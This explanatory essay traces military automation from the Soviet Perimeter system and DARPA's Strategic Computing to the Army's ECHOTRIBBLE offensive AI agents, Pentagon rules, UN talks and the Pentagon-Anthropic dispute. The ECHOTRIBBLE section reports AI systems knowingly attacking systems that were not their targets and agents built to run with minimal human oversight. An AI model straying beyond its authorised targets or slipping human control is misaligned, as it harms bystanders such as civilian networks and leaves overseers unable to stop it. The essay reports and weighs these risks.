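Soviet leaders feared that American missiles would kill them and cut their communications before they could order a response, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to transmit the launch order without them. It tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service in 1985.

Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). By their accounts, the leadership had to activate the system in advance, during a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker then watched for a loss of contact with the leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both occurred, the crew could launch command rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

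Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version, the real "Dead Hand", although legend holds that a computer could start this sequence by itself. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has not published how much of it is now automatic.

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made war less likely, because leaders who were confident of retaliation could wait during an ambiguous alarm instead of launching at once. This is a serious argument, because false alarms during the Cold War left little time for checking. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American attack, and the crew would have had to interpret its sensor readings correctly while cut off from anyone who might have caught a mistake.

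### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1983, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA published a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence. One motive was competition with Japan, which had begun its own project to build computers that could reason. DARPA promised to demonstrate a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a system to help the navy manage battles around its aircraft carriers.

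DARPA acknowledged that commanders were worried about what autonomous systems would do during a shift from peace to war, when the rules for using force can change quickly. But it also expected a defence against nuclear missiles to depend almost completely on automation, because people could not react in time. In 1984, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected that battles produce situations that programmers did not foresee, and that software is least reliable in those situations.

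The results were modest. In May 1985, the army's vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace, and DARPA ended that project within a few years. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts the whole initiative's cost at about $1 billion over a decade. The initiative advanced parallel computing and speech recognition but did not produce the machine intelligence DARPA wanted. Japan's project also ended without a breakthrough, in 1992, so the foreign lead that had helped to justify the spending never appeared.

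### ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE is an Army Cyber Command programme to develop AI agents that attack enemy computer systems. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept on 19 October, describes the programme using documents that the army had circulated to possible contractors. The agents are supposed to find their own way through a network and "neutralize" targets there. According to Help Net Security, this means disabling or deleting them, and the programme is mainly for offensive missions. Operators could set in advance what the agents attack and where, but the project's web page says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight".

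The programme seems to be at an early stage. The army presented it to companies on 24 June, and a public notice inviting white papers from them followed on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Nobody outside the programme appears to know whether it has produced a working tool. Biddle asked Army Cyber Command how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage, but the command did not reply.

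David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have knowingly attacked systems that were not their targets. Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but the July attack supports him on this point. Other experts warned that the agents could pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a military one. This could happen even if the agents worked as the army intended. The human-written malware Stuxnet and NotPetya also reached many computers besides their main targets, so the army would need to show that its agents would be easier to contain.

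Some people in the army share these concerns. DefenseScoop reports that Army Cyber Command set up a task force in April to build AI agents, some of which already hunt for intruders on the Pentagon's network. An official who wants defensive agents told DefenseScoop that vulnerable ones would make matters worse, since an adversary could attack them. The same official called the Hugging Face incident a reality check, because the damage there was unintended and an enemy would cause damage deliberately. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes a "control deficit", in which agents are developing faster than the means to use them responsibly.

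### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover ECHOTRIBBLE because it expressly excludes cyber capabilities. The directive, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The laws of war still apply to cyberattacks, and the Pentagon has a separate process for approving them, but much of that process is secret.

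The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides case by case what is appropriate. Before fielding a weapon, its developers must:

- test it realistically, including against an enemy who adapts to it
- show that it stays within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks for instructions
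- give operators training and controls they can understand
- pass a legal review

Three senior officials must then approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar review takes place before development begins. Some supervised defences, such as a ship's automatic guns, are exempt from both reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive them in cases of urgent military need.

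Excluding cyber tools was easier to defend in 2012, when most followed fixed instructions. Like an autonomous drone, a cyber agent that chooses its own route may leave the area its commander had in mind. The Pentagon could apply the directive's tests to such agents without publishing anything about how they work.

### The UN talks

International limits are further off. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

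Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russian objections over procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The Assembly can act by majority vote, but a treaty made there would not bind the military powers that refused to join.

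Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine depends heavily on drones, so a country can evidently need these weapons and still want limits on them. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers in 1995, but armies could easily do without those. Even a strong agreement would probably leave out hacking agents, because the talks concern conventional weapons.

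### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about whether a supplier may restrict how the armed forces use its AI. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger military systems.

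The Pentagon argues that commanders, not companies, should decide how to fight within the law. In a memo of 2 March, its technology chief, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He later testified that the company had expected officers to call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. On 20 November, he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which are central to the Pentagon's suppliers (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His description goes well beyond the two restrictions in the court record.

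Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

Hegseth had used two laws, so two courts considered the matter. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and overturned one designation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military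 tasks, and that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier which openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of risk that allows the government to blacklist it (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

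The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

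Both sides have cited AI's unpredictability. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so the concern applies equally to the suppliers that replace Anthropic.

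### Does restraint hand over the advantage?

Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the security dilemma, in which each state's precautions alarm the other, is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The dilemma is severe with AI agents because a rival cannot count them from a satellite, and an agent that hunts intruders on its own side's network may need much the same skills as one that attacks another's. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that when two such systems react to each other, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds.

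The opposing view is that some rivals are aggressive rather than frightened, and will build the weapons whatever anyone else does. Russia invaded Ukraine and then obstructed the talks in Geneva, so it is hard to believe that Russia would have held back if Ukraine had.

Much of this disagreement depends on how well the weapon works. Suppose a state gives each outcome a score, with higher numbers better:

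| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State builds a reliable weapon | 4 | 1 |
| State builds an unreliable weapon | 2 | 1 |

A reliable weapon is worth building whatever the rival does, because 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. With an unreliable weapon, the state should hold back if it thinks the rival probably will too. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint has the higher expected score when

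3p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/2.

The scores are invented, and a weapon that endangered its owner badly enough would not be worth building even if the rival had one. This helps explain why agreements are possible in some areas. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it wanted, because a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner as much as its enemy.

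The case against one-sided restraint is strongest for tested defences and for drones that must work through jamming, where holding back could immediately lead to deaths. It is much weaker for offensive agents that work with minimal oversight. If one strayed into a rival's power network, the rival would see an attack by the US Army and would find it hard to check any assurance that nobody had ordered it. Testing such agents, limiting where they can go and keeping a reliable way to stop them might slow the army down, but it would benefit from these precautions even if its rivals took none.
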